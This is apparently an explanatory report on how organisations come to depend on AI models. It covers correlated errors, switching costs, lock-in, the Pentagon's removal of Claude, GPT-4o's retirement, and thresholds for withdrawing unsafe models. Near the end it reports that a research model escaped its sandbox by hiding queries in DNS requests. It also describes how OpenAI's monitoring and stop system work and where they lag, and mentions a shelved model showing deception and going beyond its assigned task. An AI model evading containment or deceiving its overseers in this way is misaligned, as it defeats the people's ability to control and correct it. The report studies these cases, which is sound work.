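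In 2021, before today's agents, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that firms can hire worse people overall when they all switch to the same hiring algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own recruiters and each firm can gain by switching. When firms judge candidates separately, one may recognise a good candidate whom another has overlooked, which can't happen if they all use the same ranking. Peng and Garg later argued that applicants may still benefit on average, because the firms fill about as many jobs as before and applicants who get offers have more choice.

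Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

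Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some agreement between the models is appropriate, because the employers all had the same job description and some applicants would have suited none of them.

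Flawed test questions can also exaggerate how often models err together. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models gave the same "wrong" answer, and the paper concludes that the test itself was flawed.

Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and let the majority decide. If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

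n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models together carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, barely more often than the best single model, while nine independent votes would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human readers, and some of the sentences were ambiguous.

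In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the share that correlations between pairs of models would predict. No system that chooses among the models' answers can get those problems right. The figure rests on only 17 problems, and a few of those could have faulty answer keys.

For a pair of models, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is:

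p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the invoice agent gets 5% of its 300 daily invoices wrong, or 15 a day, and a second model with the same error rate checks its work. If the two models' errors were independent, the checker would miss fewer than one of those 15. Gorbett and colleagues measured error correlations of about 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between families. With those correlations, the checker would miss nearly six errors a day if it came from the same family, and between four and five if it came from a different one. In the study, mixing families made almost no difference because the variation in the models' own error rates outweighed the small drop in correlation. A more accurate checker may therefore be a better choice for the office than one from a different company.

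The formula also applies to outages. Replacing both error rates with a downtime of 0.5% and setting the correlation to 0.1 gives the same four and a half hours of joint downtime as before.

### Does unreliability limit dependence?

Models may stay out of critical work while they are unreliable. Uptime Institute suggests that poor reliability may slow their adoption there. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it works on its own. They contrast this with aviation, where the target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A service that is down for 44 hours a year is far too unreliable for critical work.

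Frequent small failures could lead deployers to add automatic retries, a second provider and a person to check the results, and then to feel able to give the model more work. After the September outage, Dai advised businesses to use several models and prepare fallback workflows. Cornelißen, however, wrote that three hours of downtime did not justify rebuilding anything. Rabanser and colleagues say human review allowed coding assistants to spread widely despite their errors.

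This evidence is indirect because it mostly shows what commentators recommend, not what deployers do. Businesses have kept adopting models through a period of frequent outages, so availability of around 99.5% is good enough for much ordinary work. That doesn't show it would be good enough for a hospital or an electricity grid, where regulators and engineers may demand much more. Unreliability probably limits the use of models there, but it will do so less as they improve.

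The type of workaround also affects whether dependence deepens. If clerks take over whenever the agent stops, they keep their skills and the office depends less on any model. Switching to a second provider gives them no such practice. Even clerks who serve as the backup practise only when the agent fails, so they get no practice if it runs for three years without a fault.

The office could arrange that practice by having its three clerks match 120 invoices by hand one day a month while the agent handles the other 180. This would take 36 days of clerks' time a year and cost well over the £1,500 the office expects to lose to outages, so a manager who looks only at those losses would probably not pay for it.

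## Lock-in and the cost of switching models

An office that has let most of its clerks go can still change models. Whether it does depends on how much it would gain from another model and how much the change would cost. Suppose a rival model would be worth g pounds a year more to the office for T years, and the office discounts future money at a rate d. The gain from changing is:

G = g/(1 + d) + g/(1 + d)² + … + g/(1 + d)ᵀ

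The switching cost, S, is what the office pays once to make the change. It stays with its present model if G is smaller than S, and it is locked in if G is also greater than zero:

0 < G < S

If G is zero or less, the office already has the model it would choose if it were starting over, and it stays because it is satisfied. Satisfied and locked-in customers look the same in the provider's records because both keep paying. A long stay therefore doesn't prove lock-in.

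Suppose the rival would save the accounts office £6,000 a year for two years, until some newer model overtakes both. At a discount rate of 10%, G is £10,413. The costs of switching might be:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the instructions and testing them on old invoices | £5,000 |
| Moving stored notes on suppliers and past decisions | £2,000 |
| Getting approval from the bank and the auditors | £3,000 |
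| Paying out the old contract | £1,500 |
| Training staff | £1,000 |
| Repairing other programs that read the agent's output | £1,500 |
| Total | £14,000 |

The office keeps the worse model. It would switch if the rival saved more than about £8,070 a year, or if the £6,000 annual saving lasted a third year, which would raise G to £14,921. Fast progress can therefore either encourage or discourage switching. It produces rivals that are worth more, but each one stays ahead for less time, so its advantage may not repay the cost of moving.

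### What a deployer has to move

The instructions that a deployer sends to a model, called the prompt, are the most obvious thing to rewrite. Researchers have tested how well prompts transfer between models by using software to tune a prompt for one model and then giving it to another. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), tuned prompts raised scores on programming tasks by an average of 3.5 points for the model they were tuned for and 1.3 points for other models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that 31 of 49 transfers between models improved results on chess puzzles and 16 made them worse. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which used 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another, accuracy fell by 1.4% on average when a model received a prompt tuned for a different one.

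These effects are small, so a prompt probably ties a deployer to its model less than one might expect. However, the tests used short tasks with definite answers, whereas an agent's prompt has to guide a long series of choices between tools. Average scores also hide changes in individual answers. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, the borrowed prompts altered about one answer in ten, though overall accuracy barely moved. An accounts office that saw the same average score after switching models would still have to find out which invoices the agent now handled differently. Its test invoices may not help much, because the staff chose them to catch the old model's mistakes.

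Notes that an agent keeps in plain English are easy to move to a new model because they work with any model. Some deployers instead train a "soft prompt" for each user, a string of numbers that steers one particular model towards that user's preferences. Other models cannot use it because they represent text with different numbers. *Don't Start Over* (2026) proposes training a small converter on selected users, then using it to translate everyone's soft prompts for the new model, so the deployer doesn't have to retrain each one.

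Other obstacles to switching have little to do with the model's technology. A contract may commit the deployer to a minimum payment, and a bank or an army will want to approve the new system before it handles real data. Staff also know which mistakes the old agent tends to make. A clerk who has learned that it misreads credit notes checks those first, but that knowledge may be useless with a new model that reads credit notes well and gets currencies wrong.

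### Programs that nobody recorded

The last item in the office's table is the hardest to estimate. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Technical debt is the later work that a software team creates for itself by taking a shortcut. One source is undeclared consumers, the paper's term for programs that use a model's output without its operators' knowledge.

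Suppose the company's treasury team has a spreadsheet that reads the invoice agent's log every night and adds up the invoices marked "matched" to forecast how much cash the company will need the next day. The accounts office doesn't know the spreadsheet exists. When the office switches to a model that writes "approved" instead, the forecast drops to zero, and the treasury team may spend a morning looking for the fault in its own work.

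Sculley and colleagues wrote about older kinds of machine learning, such as models that predict clicks on advertisements. They drew on engineering experience and did not count how often the problem occurs. It is probably at least as common with language models, because their output is ordinary text that any person or program can copy. The paper suggests restricting access so that a program has to register before it can read the output. If an office does this from the start, it will know what it has to repair when it switches models. Otherwise, it will leave £1,500 out of its estimate and discover the cost after the switch, which may make it reluctant to switch again.

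### How an early lead can lock in a market

A whole market, not just a single deployer, can become locked in if each customer's choice makes the same choice more attractive to the next. The economist Brian Arthur developed a model of this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and the model became widely known through an article he published in 1989.

In the model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Each person chooses once. People belong to one of two groups with different tastes, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds an amount r to its worth for everyone who comes later. If a group values A at a and B at b before anyone has adopted either, and nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters, its members choose A when:

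a + r × nA > b + r × nB

The same condition can be written as r(nA − nB) > b − a. Suppose the group prefers B by 5 units and r is 0.1. Once A leads by more than 50 adopters, the lead is worth more than 5 units and even this group chooses A. From then on everyone does, so A's lead can only grow. If r were 0.5, a lead of more than 10 would be enough. If r were zero, each group would always choose its own favourite.

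Chance decides which technology wins. Suppose the other group prefers A by 5 units and the next person is equally likely to come from either group. The lead then moves up and down like a running count of heads minus tails until one technology is more than 50 adopters ahead, which takes about 2,600 adopters on average. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* describes these early fluctuations as small events that positive feedback magnifies. Early luck can leave everyone with A even when B would be worth more by now with the same number of adopters, for example if each adoption adds only 0.1 to A's value but would have added 0.2 to B's.

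Language models have some of these increasing returns. A popular model has more contractors who know it and more published advice on how to use it, and its revenue helps to pay for the next version. But when someone writes an MCP server for an office that uses Claude, the same server will work with a rival's agent, so the adoption adds roughly the same amount to both technologies and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Customers can also choose again next month, when the rival may have improved. If B improves by 10 units, the group in the example prefers it by 15, and A needs a lead of more than 150 to keep them.

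Economists disagree about how often lock-in does harm. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis separate three claims about it. The first is that an early choice can have lasting effects that nobody minds, such as which side of the road a country drives on. The second is that people can regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew at the time. Both situations are common, but in neither did anyone pass up a better option they knew about. The third claim is that people stay with a worse technology when they know of a better one and would gain overall by switching. Only the third would show a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it requires highly restrictive and implausible assumptions.

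Liebowitz and Margolis's reasoning fits the switching inequality. If G is smaller than S, moving would waste money, so a deployer that stays has made no mistake. If the combined gain to all customers is larger than the cost of switching, a rival company can profit by paying part of that cost, perhaps through a discount or free help with the move. Their example is video recorders. Buyers wanted tapes that could record for longer, and VHS offered them, though many people believed it had beaten a better format, Betamax, through an early lead.

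Defenders of Arthur's side dispute this reading of the history. They add that any one company may find the gain hard to collect. If a thousand customers would each benefit from moving together but lose by moving alone, each has a reason to wait for the others. That seems a weak constraint on an accounts office, which can change its model without asking anyone. A different gap in the argument matters more for AI safety, because G includes only what the office itself gains. If the office's model might harm people elsewhere, keeping it can be right for the office but wrong for everybody else, even if markets work exactly as Liebowitz and Margolis think.

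### Stuck with a version, a provider or any model at all

A deployer could be locked in to one version of a model, one provider, or language models in general, and people who warn about lock-in to AI don't always say which.

| Locked in to | Alternative | Main switching costs |
|---|---|---|
| One version | The same provider's next version | Testing and adjusting prompts |
| One provider | Another provider's model | Testing, approvals, contracts, rebuilding connected software |
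| Language models in general | People or conventional software | Hiring, training, new procedures |

Lock-in to a version usually has a time limit, because providers retire old versions. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that developers typically announce a version's retirement after eleven months and stop serving it after sixteen. The deployer must then move whether or not G exceeds S. Models that anyone can download have no such limit. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that two of these open-weight models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, still received more requests than the company's later V3.2. Some customers may simply have been content with the older models.

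The definition of lock-in fits less well when applied to language models in general. To replace its agent, the accounts office would have to hire and train five more clerks and pay them every year, so going back would leave it worse off and G is negative. By this definition, the office depends heavily on having a model but is not locked in to one.

That could change if someone found a dangerous fault in every available model. The office might then want to stop using models, or the government might want it to. G would become positive, but by then few people might know how to match invoices, and those who did would be in demand everywhere. Measures that make it easier to swap providers can make it harder to do without models altogether, because they give the office less reason to keep its clerks.

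### How often customers switch

The best data on switching come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models through a single API. Customers can change models by editing one line of text. Zhang and colleagues used its records from February 2024 to October 2026 to track model versions after launch. They counted a version as frontier if it was among the most capable tenth on sale when it came out. A typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and had about 4% of its initial share left after a year. Newer versions from other companies took roughly four fifths of the lost share, or two thirds under a different definition of the frontier.

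How quickly a frontier version lost share depended on the type of work. Its share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play. It didn't decline at all in translation, perhaps because older models already translate well enough.

A falling share doesn't prove that customers left. Revenue on the marketplace grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version could keep all its customers and still lose most of its share to models that new customers chose. The median frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than it had at first. Zhang and colleagues found losses of share within individual applications too, so new customers don't fully explain the decline. Even within an application, though, developers could leave old work on the old model and give new work to a newer one.

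It is just as hard to tell why customers stay with a model. Fradkin (2025) noted in *Demand for LLMs* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept strong demand in early 2025 although it cost $3 per million tokens and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Gemini also scored higher on a coding test, with 72.9% against 60.4% for Claude without extended reasoning. Programmers may have been satisfied with Claude because of something the test didn't measure. Or their coding tools may have worked best with Claude, which would be closer to lock-in.

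Price comparisons also give some evidence of how readily customers switch. *State of AI* (2026) compared models on OpenRouter and found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use. Cheap models are often weaker, so this doesn't show how customers would respond if one model cut its price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open model. A company that charged 10% more had about 11% less use. Customers seem quick to move when the model stays the same and they have nothing to retest, although OpenRouter's own software makes some of these choices for them.

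Demirer and colleagues also had records of firms' model use on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most of the firms with several models used one of them for more than 90% of their work, which suggests that they were trying out the others. These figures may also overstate how many firms had a second provider. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so a firm with two models probably got both from OpenAI. Some firms with one model on Azure may have bought another elsewhere, though.

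The market as a whole shows little sign of the runaway lead in Arthur's model. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most-used models in December had existed in February. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measured concentration by summing the squares of companies' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, equivalent to going from about two companies of equal size to nearly five.

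Most of this evidence comes from customers who can easily leave. Large organisations with negotiated contracts don't appear in the OpenRouter data, and Zhang and colleagues expect those that have formally tested their systems with one model to switch more slowly. The US Defense Department is an extreme example of such an organisation.

### The Pentagon removes Claude

Anthropic won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude became the first model approved for the military's classified networks. Anthropic and the Pentagon then fell out because Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for any lawful purpose. In mid-February 2026, an official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) admitted that Claude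 would be hard to replace quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Most had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months because it had already built Claude into military platforms, as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*. That period would run until the end of August. According to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described the six months as time for Anthropic to hand its services over to another provider.

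That same week, xAI had become the second company approved for classified use, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified systems within hours of the order, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The department therefore had alternatives from the beginning, and the delay came from the work of moving to them.

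A Reuters report in Air Force Times describes that work and includes counterparts to nearly every item in the accounts office's table. One contractor expected approval of changed systems to take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir's Maven, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting, relied on prompts and workflows that its developers had built with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. Developers elsewhere stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and one contractor said operators had only just become comfortable with AI.

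The department also ordered its contractors to find out and report how much they relied on Anthropic. This suggests the department had no complete list of where Claude was in use, the problem Sculley and colleagues had described on a smaller scale.

Some of the delay was not technical. Some staff told Reuters that Claude was better than the alternatives, and a Pentagon technologist said that colleagues were "slow-rolling" its replacement. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping the two sides would settle. Smaller companies with defence contracts had more reason to hurry. Within days of the order, ten firms backed by the investor J2 Ventures had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and were looking for a replacement, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

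The military moved away from Anthropic's models in stages. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven. But parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 only in June, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). They had kept access to an Anthropic model for more than three months after the order.

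The removal was still unfinished at the end of August. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Vincent (2026) reported his remarks in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

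Michael's account should be treated with some caution. He spoke for one side of a legal dispute and had an interest in showing that the department could manage without Anthropic. He didn't say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or amount of work, and the remaining 10% could have been the hardest part. His statement about Maven is also hard to reconcile with Reuters' earlier reporting, in which sources said the military was still using Claude despite the ban and some staff were putting off the change. The two accounts could both be accurate if Maven moved in late spring or early summer. In that case Palantir would have needed only a few months, far less than the 12 to 18 that Saunders had mentioned, possibly because changing the model inside Maven didn't count as installing a new system.

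Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster. In the spring, a contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers. Newer models may explain the difference, or each man may have passed on the opinions that suited him. People who had spent months learning one model may also have underrated the others until they had to use them.

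The case is strong evidence of high switching costs between providers. The department could leave its provider, but it needed more than six months to do so, even with a presidential order and approved competitors available. Whether it was locked in before the order depends on whose judgement counts. Many users still thought Claude was the best model, so they weren't keeping a model they would have rejected if choosing again. Senior officials disliked Anthropic's terms but kept using Claude while they threatened to drop it, which fits the definition of lock-in better.

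There is much less evidence on whether the Pentagon could have done without language models. One official told Reuters that staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some searches that Claude used to do, and Saunders warned of lost productivity. The department didn't try to run its systems that way for long, because other models took over. Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake and the department needed several. Having several would make it easier to drop the next provider, but not to do without language models.

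The courts have also treated the danger as specific to one provider. A federal appeals court upheld the ban by two votes to one on 25 September, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority cited Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. An outage at a provider whose models have fewer restrictions could also cause an operation to fail.

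### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American businesses were building on Chinese open-weight models and that removing them later would take years. Companies can download and keep these models, and the chairs say businesses use them because they are cheap, capable and easy to customise. The chairs also consider the trend a security risk. The Record covered their report, whose examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

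That forecast comes from politicians who want restrictions now, and the Pentagon's experience suggests a single organisation can move faster. But the Pentagon could give orders to its staff and contractors, and it knew which company supplied the model. An open-weight model has no provider that can retire it or list its customers. Companies can also modify it and build it into products whose buyers may not know it is there. Removing the model from one company might take months, and finding every company that uses it could take much longer.

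The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models as an alternative. Companies that followed this advice would switch suppliers but still depend on language models.

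## Withdrawing a model that may be unsafe

A deployer whose model works well has little reason to prepare for losing it, so the deployer's dependence and switching costs tend to grow. This does no harm as long as the model is safe. But people can discover a serious fault after years of good service, and by then withdrawing the model may be very expensive.

The evidence that a model is unsafe will probably be incomplete. Suppose a researcher finds that the model behind thousands of invoice agents hid its actions from the person checking its work in a few laboratory tests. Nobody has seen it do this with real payments. The provider has to decide whether to withdraw the model before anyone can be sure that it would.

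### How likely the danger has to be

Write p for the probability that the suspicion is true, H for the harm that withdrawal would avert if it is, and C for the cost of withdrawal. C includes what deployers lose while they work without the model and what they spend on replacing it. Keeping the model carries an expected loss of pH, while withdrawing it costs C whether or not the suspicion is true. Withdrawal therefore pays when:

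p > C/H

Suppose keeping a dangerous model in use would cause $100 billion of harm (H). If few organisations depend on the model and withdrawing it would cost $1 billion (C), withdrawal is justified once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. If many have built their work around it and C is $20 billion, the threshold is 20%. A 10% probability of danger would therefore justify withdrawal early on but not once many organisations depend on the model, even though the model is no safer.

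The rule treats a 10% chance of losing $100 billion as equal to a certain loss of $10 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid that gamble, which is why they buy insurance. A cautious decision-maker would therefore withdraw the model somewhat below the threshold.

### Waiting for better evidence

Whether to wait depends partly on how C changes in the meantime. Suppose p is 5% and C is $4 billion, so the threshold is 4% and withdrawal is barely worthwhile. A year-long investigation has a one-in-three chance of raising p to 15%, and otherwise clears the model.

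If C stays at $4 billion, waiting is probably the better choice. The provider withdraws the model only if the result is bad, so the expected cost of withdrawal is $1.3 billion. Waiting is then better unless more than about half of the harm would occur during that year.

But the cost of withdrawal, C, tends to rise as fallbacks decay. If C reaches $20 billion during the year, the threshold for withdrawal rises to 20%, and the provider would keep the model even after the bad result. The investigation could then no longer change the decision, so the expected loss would stay at $5 billion, compared with $4 billion for withdrawing at the start.

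### Partial withdrawal and replacement

A provider can restrict a model without switching it off for everyone. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien et al., 2023) describes restrictions ranging from blocking particular users and limiting the number of requests to removing a capability, banning some uses and shutting the model down. The table uses invented figures to apply the formula to four choices for the entrenched model.

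| Action | Cost | Harm averted if the suspicion is true | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all uses, with no replacement | $20 billion | $100 billion | 20% |
| Stop only the riskiest uses | $2 billion | $80 billion | 2.5% |
| Replace it with a model that lacks the fault | $5 billion | $100 billion | 5% |
| Replace it with a model that has an 80% chance of sharing the fault | $5 billion | $20 billion | 25% |

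Stopping only the riskiest uses is by far the easiest step to justify. Stopping the remaining uses as well would cost another $18 billion and avert $20 billion of harm if the model is unsafe, so it would be worthwhile only if the probability that the model is unsafe is above 90%. Replacing the model also costs little, but it may avert little harm, because models often make the same mistakes. With these figures, replacing the model is worse than doing without one if the new model has more than a 75% chance of sharing the fault.

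Exemptions can also leave the danger in place. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a political group uses agents to destabilise a small country, and the provider reduces the number of requests customers can make but exempts approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy companies. That works because the danger comes from outsiders misusing the model. If the model itself were at fault, the same exemption would keep it running where a mistake could do the most damage.

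### Harms without a price, and who pays

C and H can be measured in units other than money. If withdrawing a hospital's model would cause 20 deaths through slower diagnosis and avert 2,000, the threshold is 1%. Some harms, such as the permanent loss of democratic government, have no agreed unit. Someone who treats H as unlimited gets a threshold of zero, so the faintest suspicion would justify withdrawing any model, including its replacement. The formula gives no useful guidance in that case. It may work better to agree in advance which findings will lead to a model's withdrawal, without trying to quantify the harm.

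Whoever decides whether to withdraw a model may face different costs from everyone else. Suppose the provider would lose $2 billion in revenue by withdrawing it and would have to pay at most $5 billion of the damage if it proved dangerous. The provider's threshold for withdrawal would be 40%, twice the 20% for society as a whole, so it could keep a model in use that should be withdrawn. If most customers would move to the provider's newer model, though, it might lose only $200 million, and its threshold would be 4%. It could then withdraw a model too readily, leaving hospitals and banks to pay for the disruption.

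O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to leave unsafe models in service more often as dependence grows. They fear that a company that shuts down a widely used model will lose customers to less careful competitors, and suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be needed to offset this disadvantage.

### Stopping a model before release

Before release, no customer depends on a model, so C consists mostly of delay and wasted computing. OpenAI stopped work on unreleased models in September 2026.

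On 20 September an OpenAI research model was training on a task in which it had to identify the author of a blog post. The model was not supposed to have access to the live internet, but the training environment did not properly filter requests to the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to find websites. *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026) describes how the model hid questions in these requests and got answers from an outside chatbot by the same route. It first tested the method by asking for the capital of France.

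According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had already introduced automatic alerts in August and told staff to pause a run if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. 罗 adds that staff were confused about whether to pause.

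OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision on 25 September, so 20 September may refer only to the training run, not the wider pause. OpenAI also abandoned the model involved and planned a new training run.

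In November, OpenAI described a new system for stopping research jobs, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it (*Control Room*). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a model must request computing each time it produces more output, and the software that runs it checks whether the job still has permission. Once Control Room has marked a job as stopped, the software rejects the next request. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions.

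OpenAI's 35-second limit for stopping a training job starts only after a person or an automatic monitor has decided to stop it. In September, most of the delay came between the alert and the stop, so a faster switch would have helped only if something had triggered it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

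Control Room also blocks all requests if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. That is a sensible default for research, where a false alarm wastes some computing. In an emergency call centre, the same default would turn a fault in the safety system into an outage. Control Room covers research jobs, and OpenAI uses separate arrangements to take down its public services.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the added cost.

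On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, the model would have been much better at working without human help. This ability made the model valuable, but it also made those faults more dangerous. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, so they lost only an improvement they had not yet used.

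On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Developers would need enough evidence of safety to continue, whereas usually they look for enough evidence of danger to justify stopping. Such a rule is much easier to adopt before release, when stopping by default would not cut anyone off from the model.

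### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Developers have sometimes withdrawn models just after release with little trouble. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. Other services had not yet had time to depend on either. But GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had been in use for over a year when the company first tried to remove it.

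On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested within hours, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 13% described dependence on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

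The posts came from only 381 accounts and all used a protest hashtag, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT's users in general. The posts still show that a provider can underestimate C if it counts only lost work. For someone who thought of GPT-4o as a friend, the new model might not be a substitute even if it matched the old one at every task.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, six months after its first attempt. It explained that some users had needed more time to move their work and had preferred the model's warmth. The company had since tried to build those qualities into newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Users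 protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The model also stayed available through the API. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) gives February 2026 as the end of API access, but OpenAI's notices contradict this. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users were building their own replacement with the API.

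Delay made withdrawal easier here because OpenAI improved the alternatives and most users moved to them. Fallbacks decay when nobody maintains them, but a provider can also use a delay to build better ones. The first removal gave users almost no chance to prepare, and most of them could not choose which model to use. Lai found that complaints about lost choice often appeared alongside demands for users' rights, though the study cannot show that one caused the other.

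OpenAI did not present either removal as an emergency. If it had removed GPT-4o because of a grave danger, restoring the model would have exposed people to that danger for another six months, and leaving it in the API would have exposed them for longer. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Such a model could become harder to withdraw because people enjoy talking to it, even if it has no plan to prevent its removal.

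### Keeping a model removable

The easiest way to prepare is to write an exit plan, which lists what the model does, which programs read its output, who or what would take over, and how long that would take. For the accounts office, writing one might take a few days, plus regular updates. The office would then know about the treasury team's spreadsheet before a withdrawal broke it. When the Pentagon removed Claude, it had to ask contractors how much they relied on the model, which a current plan would already have shown. But a plan may be wrong in ways that only appear when someone tries it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed how to shut down a model without disrupting the services built on it as a research problem.

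The office could test its plan by switching its agent off for a day and processing the most urgent invoices by hand. It should use no model during the drill, because switching to a rival would test only whether it can change providers. A monthly drill would take the same 36 days of clerks' time a year as the practice described earlier, but it would also show how many invoices the staff can handle.

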